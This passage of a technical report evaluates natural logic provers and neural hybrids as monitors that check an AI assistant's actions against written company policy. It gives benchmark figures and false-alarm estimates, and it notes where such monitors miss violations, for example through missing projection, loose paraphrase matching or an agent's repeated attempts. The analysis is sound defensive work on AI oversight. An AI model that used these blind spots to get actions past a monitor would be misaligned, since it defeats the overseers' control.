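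Many of a prover's word relations come from WordNet, which describes general English and was not written for terms such as "basic economy" or "billing-team". When a term is missing, the prover returns neutral verdicts, which the company will notice. A familiar word with a special meaning is more dangerous, because the prover will use the wrong relations without any sign of trouble. In a support department, for example, a "ticket" is a customer's request for help, but a prover could treat it as a travel document and apply the rules on travel bookings.

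The policy's own definitions are a better source, but they need checking too. The shop's policy in τ-bench gives every order one of four statuses: pending, processed, delivered or cancelled. That list would give the prover six pairwise exclusions and the fact that no other status is possible. But later in the policy, an order's status changes to "exchange requested", which is not on the list.

### How much logic the three rules need

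Moss arranges small logics on a map according to what their sentences can express, and gives the difficulty of deciding whether an inference is valid in each. The main stations are these:

| Logic | What its sentences can contain | Worst-case difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| S | "all", "some" and "no" with nouns | NLOGSPACE |
| S† | also negated nouns in any position, as in "Some non-employees are non-customers" | NLOGSPACE |
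| R | the sentences of S, plus verbs, as in "Every agent reads some file" | NLOGSPACE |
| R* | the sentences of R, plus relative clauses | co-NP |
| R† and R†* | R and R* with negated nouns in any position | EXPTIME |
| FO² | first-order logic with two variables | co-NEXPTIME |
| FOL | first-order logic with any number of variables | undecidable |

Computers can solve even large problems in NLOGSPACE quickly and with very little memory. For the hardest problems in co-NP, no known method is fast in every case. EXPTIME includes problems that provably require exponential time. In FO², even the smallest counterexample to an invalid inference may be exponentially large.

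The policy's third rule, "Every refund over $500 is approved by some manager," fits into R if the prover treats "refund over $500" as a single noun. To handle the dollar amount, someone only has to supply the fact that a $600 refund is a refund over $500.

The first rule does not fit as written, because verbs in these logics connect two things, and sending involves a sender, an object and a recipient. It can be reworded to fit R* as "Nothing that contains a customer record goes to an outsider." This leaves out the sender, which is acceptable if the monitor checks only the assistant's own calls.

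The second rule needs the most expressive logic. "Every file that the assistant deletes has approval from its owner" requires one person both to own the file and to have approved its deletion. R* can express that someone who owns a file gave approval, but it has no equivalent of "its" to specify that this file is the deleted one. FO² can express the rule with one variable for the file and one for the person. Alternatively, a program could look up the owner and the approval and label the file "owner-approved". The rule then becomes "Every deleted file is an owner-approved file", which is in S.

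A policy has only dozens of rules, so worst-case difficulty is unlikely to be the main obstacle, but it does limit how freely engineers can combine features. For example, adding transitive relations to FO², which they might do to express "larger than" and "earlier than", makes the logic undecidable. Moss's map includes decidable versions of R* with comparative adjectives, which would be a safer basis for rules about amounts and times, although none of these logics contains "must" or "may".

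### Twelve clauses of an airline policy

The τ-bench airline policy is a useful test because it was written for agents to follow, without natural logic in mind. The classification below is this report's own, and no prover has run on these clauses. It assumes that templates produce the action descriptions and that the aim is to prove violations. A clause is "in reach" if word relations and the order of whole numbers are enough. It is "in reach after rewriting" if someone must first reword it, or a program must first settle a question about time or look up a record. The remaining clauses are "out of reach".

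| Clause | Sort | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The agent cannot change the flights of a basic economy reservation. | in reach | plain prohibition |
| A reservation has at most five passengers. | in reach | six is more than five |
| The customer cannot remove checked bags. | in reach | the template compares the old and new numbers |
| The number of passengers cannot change. | in reach | adding a passenger changes the number |
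| All payment methods must already be in the customer's profile. | after rewriting | "The agent uses no payment method from outside the profile" |
| Other flight changes must keep the origin, destination and trip type. | after rewriting | a permission that becomes three prohibitions |
| The customer cannot add insurance after the initial booking. | after rewriting | "after" becomes "to an existing reservation" |
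| The agent must list the details and get a "yes" before it updates the database. | after rewriting | a program checks the order of events in the log |
| Cancellation depends on the time since booking, the cabin, the insurance and the reason. | after rewriting | exceptions and a cross-reference |
| Free bags depend on membership and cabin, and each extra bag costs $50. | out of reach | subtraction and multiplication |
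| Some customers who complain about a cancelled flight may receive $100 per passenger. | out of reach | multiplication, and a judgement about what counts as a complaint |
| The agent gives no subjective recommendations and no information from outside the conversation and its tools. | out of reach | vague, and requires a comparison with everything the agent has read |

Natural logic can handle four of the clauses as written and another five after rewriting, while three are out of reach. These proportions are a rough guide at best, since a different choice of clauses would change them. Even the easy clauses need care. Under the policy, basic economy flights "cannot be modified", but the same customers can change their cabin. If the lexicon treats a cabin change as a flight modification, the monitor will block a change that the policy allows.

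The cancellation clause takes the most work. For economy passengers, it could become "The agent cancels no reservation that is more than 24 hours old, that the airline has not cancelled, and that insurance does not cover for the customer's reason." A program has to compute the reservation's age, and someone has to judge whether the customer's reason counts as a health reason.

People find such clauses difficult too. *Benchmark: τ-bench (airline, clean)* describes a version of the test that keeps only 26 of the original 50 airline tasks. Some of the removed tasks had answer keys that contradicted the policy, for example by having the agent cancel flights that it may not cancel or issue certificates when the required conditions were not met. So a monitor that disagrees with a human answer on these clauses is not necessarily wrong.

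### Writing the policy in controlled English

The company could avoid having to rewrite the five clauses by writing its policy in a controlled form of English from the start. A controlled language has a limited vocabulary and a fixed grammar, so each sentence has only one parse. Moss's small logics are very simple controlled languages. Editing software for policy authors could reject "All agents may not delete files" as ambiguous, prompt authors to put each exception inside the rule it belongs to, and reject any noun missing from the company's lexicon.

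Writing the rules in controlled English would remove most of the parsing errors on the policy side, as templates already do for action descriptions. It would also let the company choose a logic with known limits before it writes the rules. But it would not make vague words precise. "The assistant sends no sensitive records" is valid controlled English, even though it doesn't define which records are sensitive.

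Someone also has to rewrite the existing policy in controlled English. For the cancellation clause, that means finding "the condition" two sections earlier and deciding what counts as meeting it. A mistake there does as much damage as a mistake in translating the policy into logic, but the company's staff can read controlled English and may spot the mistake.

A controlled language gives each word a single meaning, but it looks like ordinary English, so readers may miss where the two differ. If "may share records" permits every kind of sharing in that language, a manager who reads it in the ordinary way will approve a far broader permission than intended. Policy writers can reduce this risk by leaving out "may" and writing only prohibitions and requirements.

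Controlled English makes most sense for a small number of rules about actions that are hard to undo. The company can give the same sentences to both the agent and the monitor. Customers and courts will still go by the original policy, and someone has to keep the two versions consistent.

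## Natural logic provers and their results on test sets

Even when a policy is written in controlled English, a program has to find the proofs. Four well-known programs, NatLog, NaturalLI, MonaLog and LangPro, reason by natural logic without a neural network. Researchers have tested them mainly on short sentences about everyday scenes. The results show which inferences the programs get right, and we can use them to estimate roughly how many emails a prover would block by mistake.

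### How each prover searches

MacCartney's NatLog applies the edit method to two given sentences. It parses them and aligns their words to get a list of edits, and a decision tree trained on 2,449 hand-labelled edits predicts a relation for each one. The tree's features include WordNet entries, quantifier type and spelling similarity. Spelling helps NatLog match "Jimmy Dean" with "James Dean", a pair that scores 0.67 for similarity. By the same formula, "J. Meyer" and "J. Mayer" score 0.83, so a monitor built this way might mistake an outsider for an employee with a similar name.

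NatLog also simplifies the theory. It records only whether a position is upward, downward or neither, and it does not account for the fact that most verbs block exclusion. This simplification causes several of the errors below.

NaturalLI, which Gabor Angeli and Christopher Manning published in 2014, represents sentences as points in a graph, linked by edits. It searches for a path between the sentence in question and a sentence already accepted as true. Some edits are only probably valid, and a monitor that needs proofs would have to exclude them.

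MonaLog, by Hu and colleagues, works forward from the first sentence. It marks the arrows, generates every sentence it can reach with one replacement, and repeats this from each result. To generate contradictions, it swaps "no" and "some", or adds or removes a negation. It then looks for the second sentence among the entailments and contradictions it generated, ignoring differences in "a", "be" and "-ing". If it finds no match, the verdict is neutral.

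By default, MonaLog stops after two replacements. The proof about the email to the auditor needs three replacements before the negation, so MonaLog would miss that violation. Engineers could raise the limit, but the number of generated sentences grows quickly. If each sentence allows 20 replacements, two rounds produce up to 400 sentences and three rounds up to 8,000.

LangPro does not edit one sentence into the other. It searches for a counterexample, a situation in which the premise is true and the conclusion false, by a method called a semantic tableau. Abzianidze (2015), in *A Tableau Prover for Natural Logic and Language*, shows how this works for "Not all birds fly" and "Some bird does not fly". The same proof with refunds starts like this:

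1. Not every refund has approval: true.
2. Some refund does not have approval: false.
3. Every refund has approval: false (from line 1).
4. c is a refund: true (from line 3).
5. c has approval: false (from line 3).

By line 3 there is at least one exception, and the prover names it c. Line 2 rules out any refund without approval, so either c is no refund or c has approval. The tableau splits into two branches to try both:

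- c is a refund: false. This conflicts with line 4.
- c has approval: true. This conflicts with line 5.

Both branches fail, so the first sentence entails the second. To test for contradiction instead, LangPro starts with both sentences marked true.

Neither the monotonicity calculus nor MacCartney's edit method can derive this conclusion. LangPro also accepts several premises. Abzianidze uses it to show that "Several pugs bark" and "Every dog which barks is vicious" together contradict "No pug is evil." A monitor could therefore give a tableau prover the refund record and the approval record as separate premises, and the proof would show how the prover combined them.

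The drawback is a larger set of rules. LangPro had about 50 in 2015 and about 80 in 2017, and Abzianidze wrote most of them by hand after looking at sentences the prover could not handle. A tableau can also grow forever, so LangPro stops after a fixed number of steps. This limit has little effect, because 97.4 percent of the proofs LangPro found within 1,600 steps needed no more than 50. Not counting parsing time, LangPro classified 100 sentence pairs in 3.5 seconds on eight processors, which is fast enough to check an email before it is sent.

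If a premise contradicts itself, the tableaux for entailment and for contradiction can both close. The 2015 program then returned "entailment", while the 2017 version returns "neutral". A monitor should not return either answer without flagging the contradiction, since a self-contradictory action description means something has gone wrong in the template.

### What the test sets measure

FraCaS is the oldest of the usual tests. A consortium of computational linguists wrote its 346 problems in the 1990s to cover the main topics of formal semantics, including quantifiers, plurals, ellipsis and time. The sentences read like textbook examples, and 154 of the problems have more than one premise. AL Jallad, Ghneim and Rebdawi (2025) praise its systematic coverage but warn that it is too small to support broad conclusions. Contradictions are especially scarce, at about a tenth of the problems.

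The 2014 test set SICK has about 10,000 pairs of sentences based on captions of pictures and videos. It tests whether a program can combine word meanings with grammar. The sentences average about nine words and contain no names.

MED, published by Hitomi Yanaka and colleagues in 2019, tests only monotonicity. In each pair, one sentence is the other with a phrase replaced or added, and the program must decide whether the entailment holds. According to *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?* (2026), the change is in a downward position in 3,272 of the 5,382 pairs, an upward position in 1,818 and neither in 292. MED has no label for contradiction, so it can test whether a program narrows a rule correctly but not the final step, where a contradiction with the rule blocks an action.

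The same paper used MED to check a rule-based program that marks polarity. The program agreed with MED on 88.3 percent of the pairs. When it marked a position as downward, it was right in 2,887 of 3,004 cases. These figures somewhat overstate the program's accuracy, because its developers had revised the rules twice after comparing them with MED.

*Selection Shapes the Boundary* (2026) notes that semanticists still dispute the monotonicity directions of "only" and "many". "Only managers approve refunds" seems to entail "Only managers approve large refunds", but some readers reject this inference unless managers do approve large refunds. A company that writes rules with "only" should decide which reading it wants before it relies on any monotonicity arrow.

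Yanaka and colleagues also released HELP, a larger collection of monotonicity inferences for training neural models. They generated its pairs automatically, using a parser and polarity marking. HELP is a poor test of a symbolic prover because a high score could just mean that the prover uses the same rules as the program that generated the pairs.

### Results on FraCaS

Abzianidze (2020), in *Natural Theorem Proving for Natural Language*, compares the provers on four sections of FraCaS. The table gives their accuracy on problems with one premise:

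| Section | Problems | NatLog | NaturalLI | LangPro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| quantifiers | 44 | 98% | 95% | 93% |
| plurals | 24 | 75% | 38% | 75% |
| adjectives | 15 | 80% | 87% | 87% |
| attitudes, such as "managed to" | 9 | 89% | 22% | 100% |

All three provers do well on "every", "some" and "no", the words that natural logicians have studied most. The other sections are so small that one problem can change a score by 4 to 11 points.

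In its full test, from 2009, NatLog correctly classified 70.5 percent of 183 problems with one premise. For entailments, its precision was 89.3 percent and its recall 65.7 percent. A monitor that blocks actions depends on contradictions, though, and NatLog was much less precise on those. In MacCartney's table of results, only 16 of its 27 contradiction verdicts were right.

Seven of the eleven false contradictions come from the shortcut about verbs. In one, NatLog concluded that someone who lived in Birmingham in 1991 did not live there in 1992. The years exclude each other, but a person can live in the same place in both. The same error would lead NatLog to conclude from "The assistant emailed the file on Monday" that the assistant did not email it on Tuesday. The other four false contradictions involve ellipsis, as in "Bill did too", which NatLog cannot interpret.

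LangPro made no such mistakes on the 142 problems in the table's four sections, this time including those with several premises. All 14 of its contradiction verdicts were right, and its overall accuracy was 87 percent. The comparison favours LangPro somewhat because those sections do not cover ellipsis or time.

Both provers failed on one of the same problems by concluding from "Just one accountant attended the meeting" that "Some accountants attended the meeting", although the plural requires at least two. If a rule called for approval by "some managers", such a prover might accept approval from just one.

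MacCartney developed NatLog with the FraCaS problems in mind and corrected the alignments by hand, and Abzianidze used FraCaS to adapt LangPro's rules. The programs' FraCaS scores therefore show what the methods can express, but are weaker evidence of how well they would handle new sentences.

MacCartney also tested NatLog on a harder set, 800 problems from RTE3, which takes its premises from sources such as news reports. A program produced the alignments, and NatLog only had to tell entailments from everything else. Precision fell to 70.1 percent and recall to 36.1 percent. Many of these problems require paraphrase or background knowledge, which NatLog was not designed to supply, but applying company policies often requires them too.

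### Results on SICK

LangPro's best-known result is from 2015, when it reached a precision of 97.95 percent and a recall of 58.11 percent on the part of SICK that Abzianidze had set aside for testing. This version ran two different parsers and accepted a proof based on either. With only one parser, recall was at most 54.73 percent and precision was almost the same. Adding a second parser therefore seems to be a way to catch more violations with little loss of precision.

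Those figures pool entailments and contradictions. The next table separates them, using the results of a later version of LangPro that Abzianidze presented in 2020 and the 2019 results for MonaLog:

| Prover and labels | Entailment: precision | recall | Contradiction: precision | recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangPro, original labels | 96.6% | 56.9% | 98.6% | 66.9% |
| MonaLog, original labels | 97.8% | 46.7% | 80.1% | 70.2% |
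| MonaLog, corrected labels | 98.5% | 50.5% | 95.0% | 73.6% |

MonaLog is unusually precise for such a simple program. Hu and colleagues also inspected 100 of the pairs it generated and found no wrong labels, although ten of the sentences were unnatural, such as one about "a very blue sky in a blue sky". They attribute its low recall to syntactic variation. MonaLog compares strings, so it cannot by itself match "A man is playing guitar next to a drummer" with "A guitar is being played by a man next to a drummer". They added a step that turns passive sentences into active ones and "There is no girl dancing" into "No girl is dancing". A monitor that used templates would avoid most of this syntactic variation.

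Abzianidze attributes about half of the proofs that LangPro fails to find to facts about words that it lacks, such as that a hedgehog is a small animal, and about a quarter to missing rules. A company can add the facts about words in its own vocabulary.

Most of LangPro's false proofs come from WordNet, parsing errors or bad labels. The prover accepts a relation between two words if any sense of one fits any sense of the other, regardless of which senses the sentences use. It therefore wrongly concludes that "A man is crying" entails "A man is screaming". Restricting each word to its most common sense raised precision on the training pairs from 97.8 to 98.5 percent but lowered recall from 48.1 to 43.6 percent. A company lexicon with one meaning per word could avoid much of this trade-off.

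### Errors in the labels

MonaLog's two rows show how much a score can depend on the labels. Kalouli and colleagues checked 3,016 SICK pairs and changed the labels of 409. When two of MonaLog's authors reviewed the changes, they agreed with only 246, and the team settled the rest by discussion. Under the new labels, the precision of MonaLog's contradiction verdicts rose from 80 to 95 percent. Hu and colleagues had tuned MonaLog to the corrected set, which may explain some of the gain.

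Provers can help find such errors. *A Pure Logic-Based Approach to Natural Reasoning* (Abzianidze, 2015) reports that LangPro's verdicts exposed dubious problems in its test data. For example, SICK labels "A man is playing a guitar" and "A man is not playing a guitar" as a contradiction, but labels the same kind of pair about a couple looking at a map as neutral.

Both sentences in the guitar pair can be true, because there may be two men. They contradict each other only if they describe the same man. Better proofreading would not solve this problem. SICK's annotators often, but not always, assumed that both captions described the same person. Hu and colleagues counted at least 19 pairs with "man" in one sentence and "woman" in the other that SICK labels neutral, and at least 17 that it labels contradictory.

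A monitor has to settle whether two mentions refer to the same person. "A manager approved the refund" and "A manager did not approve the refund" are both true if one manager approved it and another refused. A prover that has learned from SICK to treat both mentions as the same manager would find a contradiction. A company should leave off LangPro's optional setting that reads "a man" as "the man", and should give people and files unique names in the action descriptions.

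### LangPro in French

The most recent test of LangPro is in French. In *Neurosymbolic AI for Natural Language Inference in French*, Skandalis, Abzianidze and colleagues (2025) use a neural network to assign a grammatical category to each word. A parser combines the categories into a formula, and LangPro searches for a proof. The researchers translate the French function words in the formulas into English, so most of LangPro's English rules still work.

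On a machine-translated version of SICK, the French version of LangPro had a precision of 96.8 percent and an accuracy of 71.1 percent. A program that always answered "neutral" would have an accuracy of 56.9 percent. If the paper defines precision in the usual way, these figures imply that the French system found only about a third of the entailments and contradictions. It had no French counterpart to WordNet in this test. When the team added relations from a French word database, LangPro solved 52 more of the training problems, including one that required knowing that a rhinoceros is an animal.

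The French results suggest that the prover stays precise when adapted to another language and that the main loss is in recall. But the same paper quotes a precision of only 84.2 percent for a Dutch version of LangPro.

Longer and more varied sentences are harder to parse. With one category per word, the French parser found an analysis, right or wrong, for 93 percent of the SICK sentences but only 78 percent of those in XNLI, a test with a wider range of texts. When the network could output several categories per word, the shares rose to 99 and 94 percent.

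### Language models on the same inferences

From 2019 to 2023, researchers repeatedly found that neural models struggled with monotonicity, especially in downward positions. Basmov, Goldberg and Tsarfaty (2023), in *Simple Linguistic Inferences of Large Language Models (LLMs)*, tested several models on two samples of 100 pairs from MED. A version of GPT-4 had the best score, 70 percent, on the pairs where the entailment holds. On the pairs where it does not hold, an earlier version of GPT-4 scored 88 percent and all the other models scored between 28 and 56 percent. People got about 98 percent right across all the paper's tasks.

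Those results are outdated. They come from models that are more than three years old and had to answer without examples. By May 2025, *Do Large Language Models Excel in Complex Logical Reasoning with Formal Language?* (2025) had reported a score of 94 percent on FOLIO, a set of logic problems in everyday English, for a model that worked directly from the text. The same model got every question right on a test of formal fallacies, which asks whether an argument is valid. Such problems often use "all", "no" and "not", and many take several steps, while MED problems take one.

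Searches in early December 2026 found no scores on MED or the English FraCaS for language models from 2025 or 2026. Researchers still use such tests. *COLE* (2025), a collection of French tests for language models, includes translations of FraCaS and of GQNLI, a set about quantifiers. Until someone publishes newer scores on MED, the results on FOLIO are the better guide, and they suggest that current models make few mistakes of this kind. The reason to use a natural logic prover therefore has to be that it produces a proof people can check, not that language models don't understand "no".

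### What the SICK figures would mean for a monitor

A precision of 98 percent on a test set may not be enough for a gate, because precision depends on how common violations are. In SICK, 43 percent of the test pairs are entailments or contradictions, while violations should be far rarer among an assistant's actions.

Suppose that 100 of 10,000 actions break a rule, that every description is accurate, and that the prover handles violations as well as it handles SICK's entailments and contradictions, and harmless actions as well as it handles SICK's neutral pairs. Abzianidze's 2015 paper gives no formula for precision, but the detailed results from 2020 match the usual definition, with entailment and contradiction both counted as positive verdicts.

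The test set has 4,927 pairs, of which 2,134 are entailments or contradictions and 2,793 are neutral. LangPro's recall was 58.11 percent, so it got about 1,240 of the 2,134 right. Its precision was 97.95 percent, so about 26 of its entailment or contradiction verdicts were wrong. If all 26 were on neutral pairs, its error rate on those pairs was 0.93 percent.

At these rates, the prover would catch 58 of the 100 violations among the 10,000 actions and raise about 92 false alarms on the 9,900 harmless ones, so its precision would drop from 98 to 39 percent.

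This estimate is too harsh, because a monitor would block an action only when it finds a contradiction. The 2020 results list these separately. LangPro recognised 482 of 720 contradictions and wrongly found one in 7 of the 2,793 neutral pairs, an error rate of 0.25 percent. But a monitor also has to compare each action with every rule, and each comparison is another chance for a false alarm. The next table assumes that each violation breaks a single rule and that errors are equally likely for all rules:

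| Basis of the estimate | Violations caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 figures, both relations pooled | 58 | 92 | 39% |
| 2020 figures, contradictions only, one rule | 67 | 25 | 73% |
| the same with three rules | 67 | 75 | 47% |
| the same with 30 rules | 67 | 752 | 8% |

The last row is probably too pessimistic. SICK's neutral pairs often describe similar scenes in similar words, whereas an email and a rule about refunds have little in common, so a false proof between them is less likely. Checked parses and a company lexicon would also prevent some errors.

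The seven false contradictions are also too few to estimate the error rate precisely. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.1 to 0.5 percent, which means between 10 and 51 false alarms for one rule. Some of the seven may be errors in the labels.

Recall could easily be worse in practice, because most contradictions in SICK depend on obvious signals such as "no", "not" or a pair of opposites, while many violations depend on facts about the company. Repeated attempts by the agent would lower recall further.

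LangPro missed 238 contradictions, labelling 236 of them as neutral and only 2 as entailments. A company that allowed calls labelled neutral would miss a third of the violations. Blocking those calls would stop nearly all violations, but also many harmless calls.

### From captions to contracts

The calculation wrongly treats SICK as a sample of office work. A typical SICK caption has one verb and describes something visible, unlike the cancellation clause in the τ-bench airline policy. The captions have no deadlines, definitions or dollar thresholds. They also have no names, although a monitor has to distinguish J. Meyer from everyone else.

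Contracts are more like the constraints an AI would have to satisfy. ContractNLI, which Yuta Koreeda and Christopher Manning published in 2021, contains 607 non-disclosure agreements. For each of 17 fixed statements, a program has to decide whether the agreement entails it, contradicts it or does not mention it, and find the passages that justify the answer. ContractNLI reports that exceptions are particularly difficult, for example where one clause forbids sharing information and a later one allows it in certain cases. Natural logic has the same difficulty with exceptions. A prover would also need help to find the right clauses, because it compares sentences and a contract runs to several pages.

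The tests of NatLog, MonaLog and LangPro described above include no contracts. Skandalis and colleagues list six earlier ways of using theorem provers for inference in English. The test sets for these six include FraCaS, SICK, MED and FOLIO, but no contracts or company policies.

Tests of AI agents, such as τ-bench and ST-WebAgentBench, are the closest to this task because they supply both policies and actions, but a prover cannot use them directly. Someone would first have to write templates for the tools and label whether each tool call follows each rule. The labels are needed because τ-bench mainly grades the outcome of a whole task.

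Such a test would need many more harmless pairs than SICK has. If a prover raised no false alarms on 3,000 harmless pairs, a company could be 95 percent confident that its true false-alarm rate was below about 0.1 percent. If the prover checked 2,000 calls a day against 30 rules each, that rate would still allow up to 60 false alarms a day. To lower that limit to six, the prover would have to pass about 30,000 harmless pairs without a false alarm.

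## Hybrids of natural logic and neural models

LangPro missed a third of the contradictions in SICK, often because it lacked a fact relating two words or could not match two phrasings of the same thing. Neural networks are good at relating words and matching phrasings, but they do not prove their answers. Researchers have therefore built hybrids in which a network does part of a natural logic prover's work. How much a hybrid can still guarantee depends on which part the network does.

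### Falling back on a network

In the simplest hybrid, the network handles only the cases that the prover cannot settle. Hu and colleagues used MonaLog's answer whenever it found an entailment or a contradiction, and passed all other sentence pairs to BERT, a neural language model. On the corrected SICK labels, the hybrid got 85.95 percent of the pairs right, compared with 85.00 percent for BERT alone. On the original labels, the hybrid scored 85.38 percent, below BERT's 86.74 percent. They had tuned MonaLog to the corrected labels, so it probably overrode BERT with answers that were wrong under the original ones.

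MonaLog's proofs are as reliable as before, because BERT has no part in them. But BERT's verdicts come without a proof, so a monitor built this way has to record which program gave each verdict. If BERT finds a violation where the prover was neutral, the monitor can hold the call and ask a person. It shouldn't release a call just because BERT finds that it complies, at least when the action is hard to undo.

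### Matching paraphrases

*NeuralLog* (Chen, Gao and Moss, 2021) uses a neural network for some steps of a proof. The program searches for a chain of edits that turns one sentence into another. Starting from "A motorcyclist with a red helmet is riding a blue motorcycle down the road", it deletes "with a red helmet" and "blue", which the upward arrows allow. It also has to replace "down the road" with "along a roadway". No arrow allows that, so the program uses a network trained to recognise paraphrases, which scores each pair of phrases from 0 to 1. The program accepts the replacement if the score is above 0.85. For example, "tall man" and "man who is tall" score 0.98.

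NeuralLog got 90.3 percent of SICK right, compared with 86.7 percent for BERT and 81.4 percent for the 2017 version of LangPro. Its accuracy fell to 71.4 percent without the paraphrase network and to 74.7 percent without the monotonicity rules, so it needs both. On MED it scored 93.4 percent, while a version of BERT with extra training on monotonicity scored 71.6 percent.

A high paraphrase score doesn't prove that two phrases mean the same thing. A network might accept "with the owner's knowledge" as a paraphrase of "with the owner's approval", and the monitor would then allow a deletion that the owner had heard about but never approved. A company could reduce this risk by having someone check each new paraphrase once and storing the confirmed ones in the lexicon.

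NeuralLog's judgments of contradiction would be unsafe to rely on even without the neural network, because the program looks for typical signs of a contradiction instead of proving one. One sign is a swap of subject and object, as in "The turtle is following the fish" and "The fish is following the turtle". Both sentences are true if the animals are swimming in a circle. Similarly, Ana can email Ben while Ben emails Ana.

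### Asking a language model about each phrase

The hybrids closest to a policy checker come from fact verification, where a system decides whether evidence supports a claim, refutes it, or is insufficient to do either. The usual test set is FEVER, which contains claims that people wrote by altering facts from Wikipedia.

Aly, Strong and Vlachos (2023), in *QA-NatVer*, use a language model to find the relations between phrases. Their system has three steps:

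1. It cuts the claim into phrases and aligns each one with a phrase in the evidence.
2. For each pair of phrases, it asks the model one or more yes-or-no questions about each of five relations, such as 'Is "was born" a paraphrase of "Born"?' It keeps the relation with the most confident yes, or records independence if every answer is no.
3. It passes the relations to an automaton, a small program that is always in one of three states: supported, refuted or not enough information. The automaton starts at "supported", and each relation can change its state.

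Take the claim "Anne Rice was born in New Jersey" and evidence that she was born in New Orleans. The proof runs as follows:

| Claim | Evidence | Relation | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anne Rice | Anne Rice | equivalence | supported |
| was born | Born | equivalence | supported |
| in New Jersey | in New Orleans | alternation | refuted |

The automaton is a shortened form of the join table. Its relations run from the evidence to the claim, so forward entailment means that the claim's phrase follows from the evidence's phrase:

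| Relation | From "supported" | From "refuted" |
|---|---|---|
| equivalence | supported | refuted |
| forward entailment | supported | not enough information |
| reverse entailment | not enough information | refuted |
| negation | refuted | supported |
| alternation | refuted | not enough information |
| independence | not enough information | not enough information |

Once the automaton reaches "not enough information", it stays there.

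The automaton introduces no errors, but the model can easily give it a wrong relation, because each question the model answers contains only two phrases. "In New Jersey" excludes "in New Orleans" for a person's birth but not for places where she has worked. If the model treats the phrases as exclusive in both cases, the automaton will refute a true claim about her career. NatLog made the same kind of error about living in Birmingham.

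The three steps also leave out projection, which a monitor needs for prohibitions. Suppose the evidence is "The assistant emails two customers' invoices to an outside auditor" and the claim is the rule "The assistant does not send customer records to anyone outside the company." The phrases "emails" and "does not send" are in alternation, which moves the automaton to "refuted". Customers' invoices are customer records, so the next relation is forward entailment, which moves the automaton to "not enough information", and the monitor misses the violation. With projection, "not" would turn forward entailment into reverse entailment, and the automaton would stay at "refuted".

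Leaving out projection can also produce false proofs of compliance. The automaton would derive "The assistant does not email documents" from "The assistant does not email invoices", because invoices are documents. A polarity marker such as Udep2Mono could supply the missing step.

QA-NatVer can sometimes avoid these errors by merging neighbouring phrases. In one of Aly and colleagues' examples, the claim is that someone "was incapable of writing" and the evidence is "She also wrote four books." Neither "was incapable" nor "of writing" has a clear relation to the evidence, but the merged phrase is its negation. Without merging, the system's accuracy on FEVER drops by 7.7 percentage points. However, longer phrases leave more of the reasoning to the model. If everything after "The assistant" is one phrase, the verdict depends on a single question.

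Merging also produces many possible proofs for one claim. The system chooses among them using a score that combines the model's average confidence in the relations with its confidence in the verdict when it reads the whole claim and all the evidence. A proof is therefore more likely to be chosen if the model already considered its verdict likely. Including confidence in the verdict raises accuracy by 3.7 points, but a manager reading the chosen proof would not know that it had influenced the choice.

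### Doing without training proofs

Aly and colleagues trained QA-NatVer on proofs that they had written by hand. Strong, Aly and Vlachos (2024), in *Zero-Shot Fact Verification via Natural Logic and Large Language Models*, need none. Their system, Zero-NatVer, asks a small version of Llama 3 about each relation in ten different wordings and averages the answers. They compared it with asking the same model for the verdict directly:

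| Test set | Zero-NatVer | Same model asked directly |
|---|---|---|
| Climate-FEVER | 51.1% | 58.6% |
| SciFact | 58.3% | 57.0% |
| PubHealth | 70.0% | 78.2% |
| Hover | 60.3% | 57.0% |

Asking the question directly was about three points more accurate on average. Strong and colleagues suspect that Llama had seen some of these test sets in training, which would favour asking directly. Still, the results give no reason to expect that splitting a judgement into natural logic steps makes it more accurate.

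Zero-NatVer's proofs can also contain less logic than they seem to. In one example, the claim is that *Oliver Twist* was published before *The Pickwick Papers*, and the evidence dates the books to 1837 and 1836. Natural logic has no rule for this comparison. While aligning the phrases, the model outputs that the evidence refutes "was published before", and this hint limits which relations the system can then choose. Removing such hints lowers accuracy by 6.8 points on average.

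If several relations seem to hold, Zero-NatVer picks one from a fixed order designed to avoid the verdict "not enough information". That may suit a fact-checker who wants an answer, but a monitor should favor that verdict, because a disputed relation is a good reason to ask a person.

*TabVer* (Aly and Vlachos, 2024) adds arithmetic to natural logic. To check a claim that a district has more than 12,000 inhabitants, the system takes the populations of the district's four municipalities from a table, adds them to get 12,238 and compares the total with the claim. A monitor could total a customer's weekly refunds in the same way, but an ordinary program would be safer, because in TabVer a language model picks the numbers from the table and writes out the sum.

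With 64 training claims, TabVer correctly classified 71.4 percent of a set of claims about Wikipedia tables, compared with 68.0 percent for a language model that gave the verdict directly. Aly and Vlachos also tested sensitivity to numbers by adding 1 to a number in claims that each system had correctly classified as supported. TabVer still classified 36.3 percent of the altered claims as supported, compared with 63.4 percent for the direct model. Even TabVer's error rate is far too high for checking a rule with a threshold, such as one that requires approval for a refund of $501 but not $500.

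### Writing the whole proof

*ProoFVer* (Krishna, Riedel and Vlachos, 2021) uses a single language model, BART, to write the entire proof. BART reads the claim and the evidence and produces a list of steps, each containing a phrase from the claim, a phrase from the evidence and a relation. The program blocks any output that does not fit this pattern, so BART can't invent evidence. The automaton then derives the verdict from the relations.

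Training the network required proofs for about 145,000 FEVER claims, too many to write by hand, so Krishna and colleagues generated them automatically, taking relations from WordNet and other databases. Where a relation was missing, their program tried the possible ones and kept those that led to the known verdict, so a proof could reach the right verdict through a wrong relation.

Aly and colleagues compared ProoFVer with QA-NatVer on FEVER and on Symmetric FEVER, a smaller set that exposes systems which guess the verdict from the claim's wording. They also included T-Few, a method that trains a language model to give the verdict without a proof:

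| System | Training claims | FEVER | Symmetric FEVER |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-Few | 32 | 59.4% | 73.7% |
| ProoFVer | 32 | 36.2% | 53.4% |
| QA-NatVer with BART0 | 32 | 64.0% | 80.9% |
| QA-NatVer with Flan-T5 | 32 | 70.3% | 85.8% |
| ProoFVer | over 140,000 | 78.5% | 82.1% |

T-Few and the first version of QA-NatVer use the same language model, BART0, so the proof structure seems to help when training data is scarce. This is encouraging for companies, which may have only a few dozen labelled violations.

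The ranking on FEVER reverses when people check the proofs. In a sample of 20 claims on which the two systems reached the same verdict, QA-NatVer chose the correct relation in 87.8 percent of the steps and the fully trained ProoFVer in 63.4 percent. Across FEVER, ProoFVer even gave the wrong relation to 16 percent of identical phrase pairs. A company that tested only the verdicts would miss these errors. Aly and colleagues suspect that ProoFVer learned shortcuts from its automatically generated training proofs.

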